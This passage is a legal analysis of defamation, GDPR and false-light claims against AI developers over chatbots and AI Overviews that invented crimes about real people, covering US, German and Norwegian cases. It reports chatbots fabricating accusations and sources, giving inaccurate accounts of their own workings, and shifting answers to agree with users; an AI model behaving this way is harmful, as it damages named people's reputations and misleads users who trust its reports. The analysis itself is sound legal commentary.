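A judge can end such a suit at two points before trial. On a *motion to dismiss*, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If they would, the two sides enter *discovery*, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. On a motion for *summary judgment*, the judge reviews the evidence and decides whether any dispute remains for trial. The radio host Mark Walters got past the motion to dismiss in January 2024 but lost on summary judgment in May 2025. Robby Starbuck and James Keene have got past only the motion to dismiss.

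| Case | What the plaintiff says the output falsely stated | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | He took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | 22 statements, most of them about crimes or sexual misconduct | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
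| Keene v. Google, federal court in Illinois | He was serving a life sentence for murder | Judge let part of the case proceed, September 2026; amended complaint, October |
| Wolf River Electric's suit against Google, Minnesota | The state's attorney general had sued the company | Federal judge returned the case to state court, January 2026 |

### Walters and Starbuck

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT made things up. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The think tank AEI notes that ChatGPT's replies included warnings that it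 could not open the link he had provided and had no information from the period of the lawsuit.

*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) recounts Starbuck's longer history with Google as alleged in his complaint, without deciding whether it is true. In December 2023, Starbuck wrote on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

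The 22 outputs he is suing over all came after those letters. The first five date from 14 August 2025, and the last, which falsely described him shooting a man in the leg, dates from 17 October. Four of the 22 repeat the claim about the Capitol riot. He sued five days after the last output and is asking for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A Google spokesperson responded that the issues mostly concerned Bard errors the company had addressed in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the dates of the outputs.

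Starbuck had already sued Meta that April for more than $5 million. Meta told Fortune that it had released updates to its models. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias. They did not publish the terms, and a settlement sets no precedent.

On Google's motion to dismiss, Adams applied Delaware's usual standard, under which a case can proceed if it is "reasonably conceivable" that the plaintiff could win. She describes this as a test of possibility, not probability. Federal judges require somewhat more, that a claim be plausible. Google argued that defamation plaintiffs should have to meet a stricter standard because their suits threaten free speech, but Adams found no Delaware case that clearly set one. Her ruling therefore shows that Starbuck may look for evidence, but it is a much weaker sign that he will win.

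### Whether readers would take the output as fact

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact, and developers argue that their warnings prevent this. When Riehl used ChatGPT, a notice under the text box warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. OpenAI argued that responsible users check what they read before relying on it. In *Google* (2026), the legal news service Mealey's reports that Google made a similar argument against Keene, telling the judge that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts.

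Judge Cason accepted the argument in Walters's case, holding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that the output stated "actual facts" about Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes this result both to the warnings and to Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. But most readers are not in Riehl's position. A landlord who searches for an applicant's name may see one summary and a small notice, and have no inside knowledge to check the summary against. Eric Goldman's blog points out that suits of this kind will fail if the standard warnings are enough by themselves.

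Law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view. In one of his *Large Libel Models* posts for Reason, he argues that a communication can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. For example, someone who says "I've only heard this second-hand, but Vasskamp robbed a charity" may still ruin her reputation, even though the listener has been warned. He also quotes OpenAI's warning, published with GPT-4, that false statements can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. This makes it harder for a company to argue in its defence that users distrust its model's output.

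The other two judges have not had to choose. Adams would not yet consider Google's warnings because she had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. Bot Mutiny reports that in Keene's case, Judge Durkin treated whether a warning appeared at all as a disputed fact. Google also assumed, for the purposes of its motion in Delaware, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams's opinion doesn't decide that question. Some coverage could suggest that it does.

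The courts also differ on whether the actual reader has to believe the statement. Cason held that because Riehl did not believe the output, it conveyed no defamatory meaning to him. Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, so Starbuck does not have to show that anyone believed it. The Delaware rule fits the harm better, since an organiser can cancel a concert over an accusation that seems unlikely to be true.

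To be defamatory, a statement that readers take as fact must also be false, and small inaccuracies don't count if the gist is true. Sergii Grybniak's suits concern outputs stating that a court had held him responsible for fraud. The SEC did accuse him of fraud, but according to the complaint that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, he settled under one provision about registration and two that require only negligence. A regulator's accusation is quite different from a court's finding, so I think his claim meets the falsity requirement, though not by a wide margin.

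Keene's claim about the murders is very strong, and his other claims are weaker. His story became the television series *Black Bird*, in which he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison on the FBI's behalf. The life sentence in Google's summary is probably that man's. The amended complaint also objects to a September 2026 summary that called Keene a former "drug-dealing kingpin", and to another that mentioned a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies selling guns or being a kingpin. If the marijuana conviction is real, Google can argue that the gist of these later summaries is true, but it can't argue that about the murders.

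### Whether anyone else read it

Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same words for every reader, a chatbot usually generates a new answer each time, so a plaintiff's own screenshot doesn't show that anyone else received the accusation. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who read any of the 22 outputs, or in what circumstances.

Starbuck had alleged that the readers included his children and colleagues. He also described two people who approached him in 2025, one who asked whether the assault allegations were true and another who believed he had taken part in the riot. He further alleged that, according to the output of Google's chatbot, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

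Adams found this sufficient for now. She reasoned that a victim of mass publication cannot be expected to describe how each of thousands of readers came across a statement, and cited another court's observation that judges presume publication when an article appears in a circulated periodical. The comparison is reasonable for an AI Overview if Google shows much the same summary to everyone who searches for a name. It is weaker for a private conversation with Gemini, where the next user may get a harmless answer.

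Adams conceded that Starbuck may struggle to prove that third parties received the statements. She mentioned that he may have been the only recipient of the 22 outputs, in which case there was no publication and his claim would fail. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people would eventually have to give their names and testify.

The other plaintiffs have less trouble here. Everyone agrees that Riehl read the statement about Walters. In his complaint, Keene names people who he alleges saw the same or similar results. Starbuck's best evidence would be Google's logs, which he can now request.

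### Fault and the people responsible

Cason considered both degrees of fault in Walters's case. Under the lower one, negligence, Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how hard the company had tried to prevent it. The Supreme Court had ruled out such liability without fault for defamation in *Gertz*.

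Walters had to show what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had not done it, but he offered no evidence on either point. Another plaintiff might do better, for example by having an engineer testify that comparing each accusation with the page it cites would have caught the error at little cost, and that a competitor already does this. Eric Goldman's blog raises a problem with this approach. If judges measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets its own standard, which smaller developers may fail to meet.

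OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure. Cason agreed, noting that Walters's programme draws 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce false output, and Walters did not call anyone to rebut this.

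Goldman's blog reads the ruling as implying that such efforts always rule out actual malice. I doubt other judges will go that far. A newspaper with an excellent fact-checking department can still print a story its editor knows is false, and a developer can reduce errors in general while leaving one it knows about uncorrected.

Adams explains that to prove actual malice against an organisation, a plaintiff must trace the knowledge or recklessness to the people there who were responsible for the publication. For a newspaper article, that usually means a reporter or an editor. For a chatbot, it is unclear who those people are. Google argued that Starbuck's letters had reached its lawyers, not the engineers in charge of the output. Adams replied that managing an AI product is a team effort, and that she was not convinced the team excluded the legal department.

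She also accepted that invented sources can support an inference of actual malice, as in cases about human writers. That inference is weaker for language models. A journalist who makes up a source knows that it doesn't exist, but a language model produces false citations through the same process of prediction as real ones, and the company's staff may not know about them. When ChatGPT cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article to support an accusation against Jonathan Turley, this showed that the model was unreliable but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to harm him.

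### What a complaint changes

In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, a Reason post prompted by a Munich court's order against Google, Volokh argues that a company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if it learns that its software regularly outputs a specific false statement and doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. A complaint is usually the best evidence of what the company knew. Volokh adds that private figures might recover proven losses if they show that the product's design was negligent.

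In Walters's case, the company's general knowledge that its model sometimes invents things was not enough to show actual malice. It would look like actual malice on almost any reading of the rule if staff received a complaint that the model had invented a person's criminal conviction, confirmed that the claim was false, and did nothing for a year while the model kept repeating it.

Starbuck's case may fall between these. His letters told Google that its products were producing falsehoods about him, but neither side gave the court copies, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. She pointed out that they might have listed the accusations in the 22 outputs. If they did, and the people responsible read them and could have acted, he has good evidence of actual malice. If the letters instead complained about the riot and didn't mention a shooting, Google would have known that its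 model made up crimes about him, without knowing about the shooting it would make up in October. No US ruling has yet settled whether that knowledge is enough to show actual malice.

Two people approached Starbuck at unspecified times in 2025. If they read the false claims in the spring, the letters of July and August came too late to show what Google knew when it published those claims. Google raised this objection, and Adams left it for discovery.

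His posts about Bard add a little. They concern an older product and statements he is not suing over, but Google later merged Bard into Gemini, so Adams would not rule out a shared problem. The technical connection is uncertain, because a new model may have learned a similar association from similar text, or the two sets of errors may have nothing in common except the name.

Keene's allegations come closer to the extreme case. He says that he first complained on 27 May 2025, that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI, and that a summary in June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge treats him as a public figure for a limited purpose, so he must prove actual malice. An apology would help him do so, because it would suggest that people at Google had accepted that the statement was false, not just that they knew he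 denied it.

Google could answer that it tried to fix the error and that the error came back. Failing to fix an error is different from being indifferent to it, and models can repeat an old claim under a new wording. Records of what a company tested after a complaint, and how often the statement recurred, would therefore help its defense. In Starbuck's case, Google objected that he hadn't explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding case that required Starbuck to explain this at this stage, but a jury may well want an explanation.

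### Chatbots' statements about themselves as evidence

Two of Starbuck's allegations come from Google's chatbot. One is the figure of 2,843,917 users. The other is that Google deliberately engineered a bias against him (Claims Journal, 2026). According to the complaint, the chatbot's output described a bias designed to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically.

Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI on these points while arguing that it constantly made things up about him. Adams answered that disregarding the statements would require her to draw inferences in Google's favour, which a court may not do on a motion to dismiss. She said that for the number to be accurate, the product would have to keep track of the users it gave information to, count its false answers correctly, and report the total without manipulation by Starbuck. For the 
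statements about bias to be accurate, it would have to be able to examine its own programming, learn from it that Google had engineered it to defame people like him, and report this correctly.

A short calculation shows how little the Delaware standard requires. Suppose that each of the three conditions for the number had a 20% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three were true would be:

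0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

That is less than 1%, but still possible. A federal judge who asked whether the allegation was plausible might well have rejected it.

Without records to support it, the chatbot's exact seven-digit number is almost useless as evidence. A model's weights do not change when somebody asks it a question, so they can't contain a running count of its users. That information would be in Google's logs. The chatbot could report it only if Google's software gave it access to those logs and someone had already worked out which of millions of answers about Starbuck were false.

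The alleged admission of bias has a different problem, which is that a model's account of its own workings is also generated text, and experiments have found some such accounts to be wrong. Gemma 2 2B tended to answer that it knew people and things it had no facts about. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain how it did so, it described the standard method of carrying the one. But inside the model, one pathway had estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit.

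Leading questions make such accounts even less reliable. Questions with a false premise caused errors in every model in the Arabic tests, and models also adapt their political answers to whoever seems to be asking. If a prompt assumed that Google had targeted conservatives, a confession would be a natural continuation.

A model might correctly describe a tendency it acquired in training, but this would not show that anyone intended the tendency. Gemini might be harsher towards conservative activists because of the text it learned from, without any executive having wanted this. A claim by the model that executives planned it would need to be based on some record of the plan, such as a memo in its training text or an instruction in its system prompt.

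Discovery offers better ways to test the claim of bias. Google's training records and system prompts could show whether anyone had singled out Starbuck. Experts could also repeat his questions to the chatbot, replacing his name with a left-wing activist's. If the chatbot then produced a similar admission of engineered bias against the left, its original admission would not be evidence of bias.

### Damage

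Walters's case would probably have failed on damages alone. According to Eric Goldman's blog, Walters conceded under oath that the output had caused him no loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of a loss, would have required proof of actual malice because the statement concerned a matter of public interest. A complaint to the company can show what its staff knew, and in Georgia, at least, failing to ask for a correction can also reduce what a plaintiff may recover.

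In Starbuck's case, the two sides disagreed about which state's law applied. Delaware recognises *defamation per se*, which lets plaintiffs sue over certain kinds of accusation without proving financial loss. Google argued for the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume damages. It also said he had not explained how the outputs hurt his reputation.

Adams decided that she did not have to choose between the two states' rules, because Starbuck's allegations satisfied both at the pleading stage. Tennessee's supreme court has held that evidence of humiliation or emotional distress can be enough, even without a financial loss. Starbuck alleged that he feared someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family. He said that the police had arrested a person for threatening to kill him, that the FBI was investigating other threats, and that the killing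 of the political commentator Charlie Kirk had made his fear worse.

Proving that Gemini's outputs caused his fear will be harder, because Starbuck is a well-known activist who might receive death threats regardless of what Gemini wrote about him. Some of his fear may be unrelated to the outputs, and he will have to show which part they caused. A threat that repeated one of the crimes Gemini invented would be much better evidence than one that complained about his politics.

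Wolf River Electric has a more conventional claim for lost business. According to Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. A company cannot suffer emotional distress, so its claim depends on harm to its reputation and revenue. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four of the company's officers are also suing and that some of the summaries named them. The plaintiffs also allege that none of the websites Google cited supported the AI Overview's statement.

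The company will have to link each cancelled contract to the summary. It is more likely to manage this than most individuals, because a customer who cancels a solar installation may write to explain why. If the judge also treats the company as a private figure, it would need to prove only negligence, and the case could test what care Google owes people when it summarises the web. A judge has considered little of this yet. The two sides spent much of the first year arguing over which court should hear the case, and Google lost that argument because it had missed a deadline.

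The sums plaintiffs ask for are a poor guide to what these cases are worth. Keene's amended complaint gives $2.5 million in one place and "$250.000.000" in another, which is 100 times as much if the full stops are meant as commas.

In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* noted that no US court had awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot, according to techyes' *Anti diversity activist robby starbuck is suing google now*. The 2026 rulings in the Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River cases awarded no damages; they decided only whether or where the suits could continue. Companies may have paid to settle, as Meta perhaps did, but the public cannot know how much.

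### Whether Section 230 protects the developer

If *Section 230* applied, a developer could win even if the plaintiff proved all four elements. This statute, passed by Congress in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts on Facebook that Vasskamp robbed a charity, she can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

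The protection depends on the words "somebody else". Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing a piece of information counts as one of its providers. No user or website had written that Walters embezzled money. ChatGPT composed the sentence, so it is hard to name another author he could have sued. This is the main reason many legal scholars think the statute does not cover generated text. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the Starbuck case with Volokh, takes the same position. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but his remark was not a ruling.

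A serious counterargument is that a chatbot is just a more elaborate tool of the same kind as a search engine. Courts have protected search engines, which also select and shorten other people's words. A model learns everything it produces from text that other people wrote, and it writes nothing until a user prompts it. Defenders of this view can add that Congress wanted to stop services from removing lawful speech out of fear of lawsuits. OpenAI's block on six names is a fair example of this problem, because it hid true information along with the false.

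I find this argument persuasive for some outputs but not for fabrications. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. This test would distinguish between chatbot outputs that the general argument treats alike. If an AI Overview copies a false accusation word for word from a local blog, the blogger supplied the unlawful part, and Google has a good case for protection. If the page accurately reports that the SEC accused Grybniak of fraud but the summary presents this as a court's finding, Google supplied the harmful part. The same would apply to the claim about Keene's life sentence if Wikipedia did not mention it, whatever sources the summary cited.

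The companies have not pressed the argument in the rulings described here. Google gave Adams three reasons to dismiss Starbuck's claim, and Section 230 was not one of them. This may be partly tactical, because to use Section 230 Google would have to name someone else who provided the accusations, while Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up both the accusations and their sources.

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck*, comes from a dispute about advertising on social media. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and made no findings about what the tools had done. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and the federal appeals court above this one may never take up the question.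 Still, if a platform can become a creator by helping with a message that began with an advertiser, it should be easier to show that a developer created an accusation that first appeared in its chatbot's output.

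## Defamation and data-protection claims in other countries

US courts have not settled whether a company is the author of what its AI writes. In a provisional ruling on 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) (case 26 O 869/26), the Munich Regional Court held that Google's AI Overviews are Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop associating two publishers with scams.

### The Munich ruling against Google

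The claimants were a publishing house, which has twelve imprints and an online shop, and one of its companies, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", as Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed signs of a scam, such as trapping customers in subscriptions and often changing names and web addresses. A second version, six days later, added bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that never took place. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another company, which did not mention the publishers.

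The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. The publishers filled in the form, and three weeks after the first letter Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. Later versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

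German law lets a victim take legal action against a *Störer* (literally a "disturber"), anyone who causes an unlawful interference or willingly contributes to one. Google argued that it was at most a contributor because an AI Overview, like a search engine, only passes on other people's content. It said it therefore had to act only when someone showed it an obvious violation, which the complaint had not done. It added that real customers had written bad reviews of the publishers, and that sensible users know to check an AI summary against its links.

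The court disagreed, mainly because the Overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other company. The text also answered the query in new words, under new headings, and ended with advice to readers. The court attributed the result to Google because Google chose to offer this AI and only Google can influence its algorithms.

Earlier rulings had protected search engines. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned that a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, and that people could not make sensible use of the internet without one. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to an AI Overview, because Google can compare the summary with its source pages without contacting their authors, and people can find those pages without the summary. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the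 publishers might have nobody to sue over less obvious ones, because no website had made the accusation. The lack of another source for the statement also makes it hard to apply Section 230 to fabrications in the United States.

As for the links, the court compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. Nothing in the Overview suggested that it might be unreliable, and it would save users little time if they had to check every link. In Mark Walters's case, Judge Cason gave much more weight to warnings, though the only reader in that case did not believe the output.

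The order is temporary, and the judges relied on affidavits, printouts and one hearing, without the full evidence of a trial. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google plans to appeal and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not the way Overviews work in general. The claimants were companies, so the court was protecting a business reputation and did not have to consider a person's privacy or dignity. The court left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. The judges thought it might be reasonable for the duty to begin with a complaint.

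Part of the judgment is relevant to skewed descriptions as well as false facts. The court classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but still prohibited it because it was based on the false connection with the other company. The court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight here because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction. Under this reasoning, Dorrit Vasskamp probably could not stop a model from describing her as "combative and divisive" based on her real speeches, but she might succeed if the model cited a shouting match that never happened as its reason.

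### Orders over Grok and Google's AI Mode

The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result eight months earlier, in LG Hamburg (2025), but gave much less explanation. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X answered a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depend on state money. It listed the campaign group Campact as getting a "high share" of its money from federal funds. Campact denies receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September, the court ordered xAI to stop making the claim, without holding a hearing.

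The judges held that xAI runs the account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there. They also rejected the idea that users discount what an AI writes, because Grok describes its answers as based on facts and users will therefore find them especially credible. A developer that advertises accuracy may thus find it harder to rely on a warning. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* adds that the exchange was publicly visible on X, which is how Campact found it. Campact therefore avoids the difficulty Robby Starbuck faces in proving that anyone else read the outputs about him.

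xAI had an opportunity to respond and offered nothing on whether the claim was true. The order is therefore weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

The claimant in a case from Aachen was an individual, like the people falsely accused of crimes in earlier sections. He had been a senior doctor and professor at a university hospital until the summer of 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him about the result of searching for his name and the German word for "suspension" in Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the answer stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. These events involved another former senior employee of the same hospital. The articles cited as sources did not name the doctor.

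The doctor wrote to Google that day, and Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court prohibited three versions of the text (case 8 O 268/26). According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court followed the Munich reasoning and also relied on Google's knowledge of the error from the doctor's two complaints. The process took less than four weeks, whereas Walters waited almost two years for a ruling and lost.

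One of the court's arguments is weak. It wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have shown that the statements were false. But models often change their answers to agree with the user, so the AI might also have withdrawn true statements if a guilty doctor had denied them. Checking whether the cited articles name the doctor is a much better test, and it would have cleared him.

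In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court in Germany rejected an application by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when read in full. The surgeons brought the case under competition law, and the judges accepted that a false Overview could unfairly obstruct a business.

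### Fault and burden of proof

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff has to prove fault and, in most cases relevant here, that the statement was false. In Germany, if the statement damages the claimant's reputation, a claimant who wants only an order to stop the statement doesn't have to prove either. German law treats the order as a way to end an interference, so it doesn't matter whether anyone at the company was careless.

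In the Munich judgment, the burden of proof depended on whether a statement would harm the publishers' reputation. Google had to prove that the publishers had demanded money from customers who had already paid, and the court held that the reviews it offered, written by unknown users, were not enough. The publishers also objected to a statement that they worked with a particular debt collection firm. Because working with a debt collector is not disreputable, the publishers had to prove that statement false. Their affidavit did not mention it, so they lost on that point.

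A German court could order Google to stop making false statements about Starbuck without deciding what Google's staff knew, which is the hardest question in his case. Damages would be harder to win because they require fault, and German courts compensate people for injured dignity only when the violation is serious.

English law, on which Canadian and Australian law build, also puts the burden of proving truth on the defendant, and ordinary liability does not depend on fault. Brian Hood would therefore not have had to prove that OpenAI knew its claims about him were false, or even that it was careless. Ashley MacIsaac's allegation about what Google knew matters mainly for the punitive damages he wants.

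Claimants in these countries face other obstacles. Since 2013, claimants in England have had to show that a statement caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to, and most of Australia adopted a similar rule in 2021. A claim over an accusation that only one sceptical user read might fail that test. In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), Australia's High Court held that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by listing a link to it. Google would have a much weaker defence if its own software had written the accusation.

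An Irish case concerns automated selection rather than a chatbot. The broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the news site BNN after Microsoft's MSN portal showed his photograph with a story about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The text may have been accurate, but the photograph connected it to the wrong man.

### Accuracy and rectification under the GDPR

People in the EU and Norway can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to *rectification*, which lets them require a company to correct inaccurate data about them.

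The GDPR covers errors that defamation law ignores. A person can complain about a wrong birthday, even if it harms nobody and no third party reads it. If Vasskamp is the only person who ever sees the false claim that she stole from a charity, she has no defamation claim in the United States, but she can still complain under the GDPR. Companies can't bring such complaints, as the Munich court noted about the two publishers.

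Lawmakers designed these rules with records in mind. If a bank has the wrong birth date for a customer, a clerk can change one field in a database. A language model has no such field. The error could be in three places:

- The *training text*. Correcting it does not change a model that has already learned from it, and in Hood's case the text was probably accurate.
- The *weights*. As the editing experiments showed, changing them to correct one fact can corrupt what the model writes about other people.
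- The *output*. This is plainly inaccurate, but the company generates a new answer next time, so correcting one answer does not correct the next.

European regulators have disagreed about whether a language model's weights contain personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so people can assert their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, took the more cautious view that the answer varies by model and depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it.

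The experiments on neurons for individual people favour the Board's view, at least for famous people. But if the model invented the theft accusation against Vasskamp by guessing, there may be no stored claim to correct, in which case only the output is inaccurate.

The law also limits this duty to reasonable steps. A regulator might decide that a company should check every criminal accusation against its sources but need not verify every birthday.

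### The noyb complaints against OpenAI

noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, has tested these rules twice. Its first complaint, in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

The second complaint was about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role or criminal record. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill his third son and was sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen does have three sons, Trondheim is his hometown, and the gap between his sons' ages was similar to the one in the story.

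The correct details made the story more frightening, because a neighbour would have recognised Holmen. They also matter legally, because noyb has a better argument that the weights contain his personal data if the model had stored facts about him. But the model may have guessed them. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it would be an easy guess for a Norwegian name. Three sons would be a luckier guess, but so many people ask about themselves that a few false stories will match real families by chance. Only tests on the version of ChatGPT he used could show whether the model had stored the details or guessed them.

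Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune its model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about Holmen, and restrict its use of his data while the authority investigates. noyb also suggested a fine, but the complaint does not ask for compensation.

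OpenAI's general position is that its output may contain errors about real people because machine learning is probabilistic. noyb treats this as an admission that OpenAI cannot comply with the accuracy rule. That goes too far, because a company can make errors and still have taken every reasonable step. But a warning doesn't correct the errors, and in 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board concluded that telling ChatGPT users about possible errors is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy rule.

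ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen. noyb attributes this to web search, which OpenAI has since added. The change helps him, but it does not show that the model would answer correctly without search. Holmen is a private man with little written about him, so the best answer a model could give is that it cannot identify him.

It is unclear when regulators will decide these questions. noyb had argued that Norway should handle the complaint because OpenAI's Irish office employed mostly sales staff and had no real power over the model. It had also accused the Irish regulator of offering companies "protection by inaction". By the end of June 2025, the Irish regulator was leading the case. noyb's case page still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint.

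In March 2023, Italy's data-protection regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT's information about people was sometimes wrong. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after introducing a way for people to request the deletion of inaccurate information. It said that correcting the information was not yet technically possible.

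### Money, an order to stop, or a correction

The best route depends on what the claimant wants.

| Route | Money | Order to stop | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defamation suit | Yes, with proof of fault | Rare, because courts are wary of banning speech | Usually only through a settlement |
| German interim order | No | Yes, sometimes within weeks | No |
| Full German proceedings | Yes, with proof of fault | Yes | Yes, including a retraction |
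| Suit in England, Canada or Australia | Yes, usually without proof of fault | Yes, usually after a trial | Seldom by court order |
| GDPR complaint to a regulator | No | Yes | Yes in law, but technically difficult |
| GDPR claim in court | Yes, for proven harm, including distress | Depends on national law | Yes in law, but technically difficult |

Fines do not compensate the person harmed. A regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its global annual turnover for breaching the GDPR, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* notes, but Holmen would receive none of that money. Claimants would also receive none of the fines of up to €250,000 per violation that the Munich and Hamburg courts threatened.

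An order to stop is also difficult to apply to a system that rarely produces the same words twice. In a trademark and competition case about perfumes, LG Berlin II (2026) noted that Google's AI generates its text anew for each search, so nobody can be sure of reproducing an answer. The Munich court treated this unpredictability as a reason to grant an order even though the accusations no longer appeared, since Google could not rule out their return and had not signed a binding promise to prevent it. German orders usually also cover new wording with the same core meaning. But a court can impose the fine only if the company was at fault, so a developer's efforts to prevent a repetition still matter.

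In a case about officials' statements, Munich's administrative court held that a claimant can obtain a retraction or correction only in full proceedings, not in interim ones (VG München, 2026). If civil courts apply the same rule to AI output, the Aachen doctor would need a second, slower case to make Google tell anyone that its answer was false. Japanese courts can order a defendant to take steps to restore a person's reputation, such as publishing an apology. For a generated summary, the most useful step would be to notify everyone who had received it.

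## False light and the right of publicity

If a chatbot invents a story that makes people admire Dorrit Vasskamp, or a company sells an accurate clone of her voice, she has no defamation claim because neither harms her reputation. She might instead sue for false light over the story, or for violation of her right of publicity over the clone.

### What a false light claim requires

Most courts that accept false light follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often rely on. The plaintiff must show that the defendant publicized a portrayal that put the plaintiff in a false light, that a reasonable person would find the false light highly offensive, and that the defendant acted with actual malice.

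The Supreme Court applied that test to a portrayal of this kind in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). Three escaped convicts had held the Hill family hostage at home and treated them politely. *Life* magazine later presented a play as a re-enactment of the Hills' ordeal, though the family in the play suffered violence and bravely resisted. The article made the Hills look heroic, but they had moved away to escape this kind of attention. The Court held that they had to prove actual malice, even though they were private people, because the subject was of public interest.

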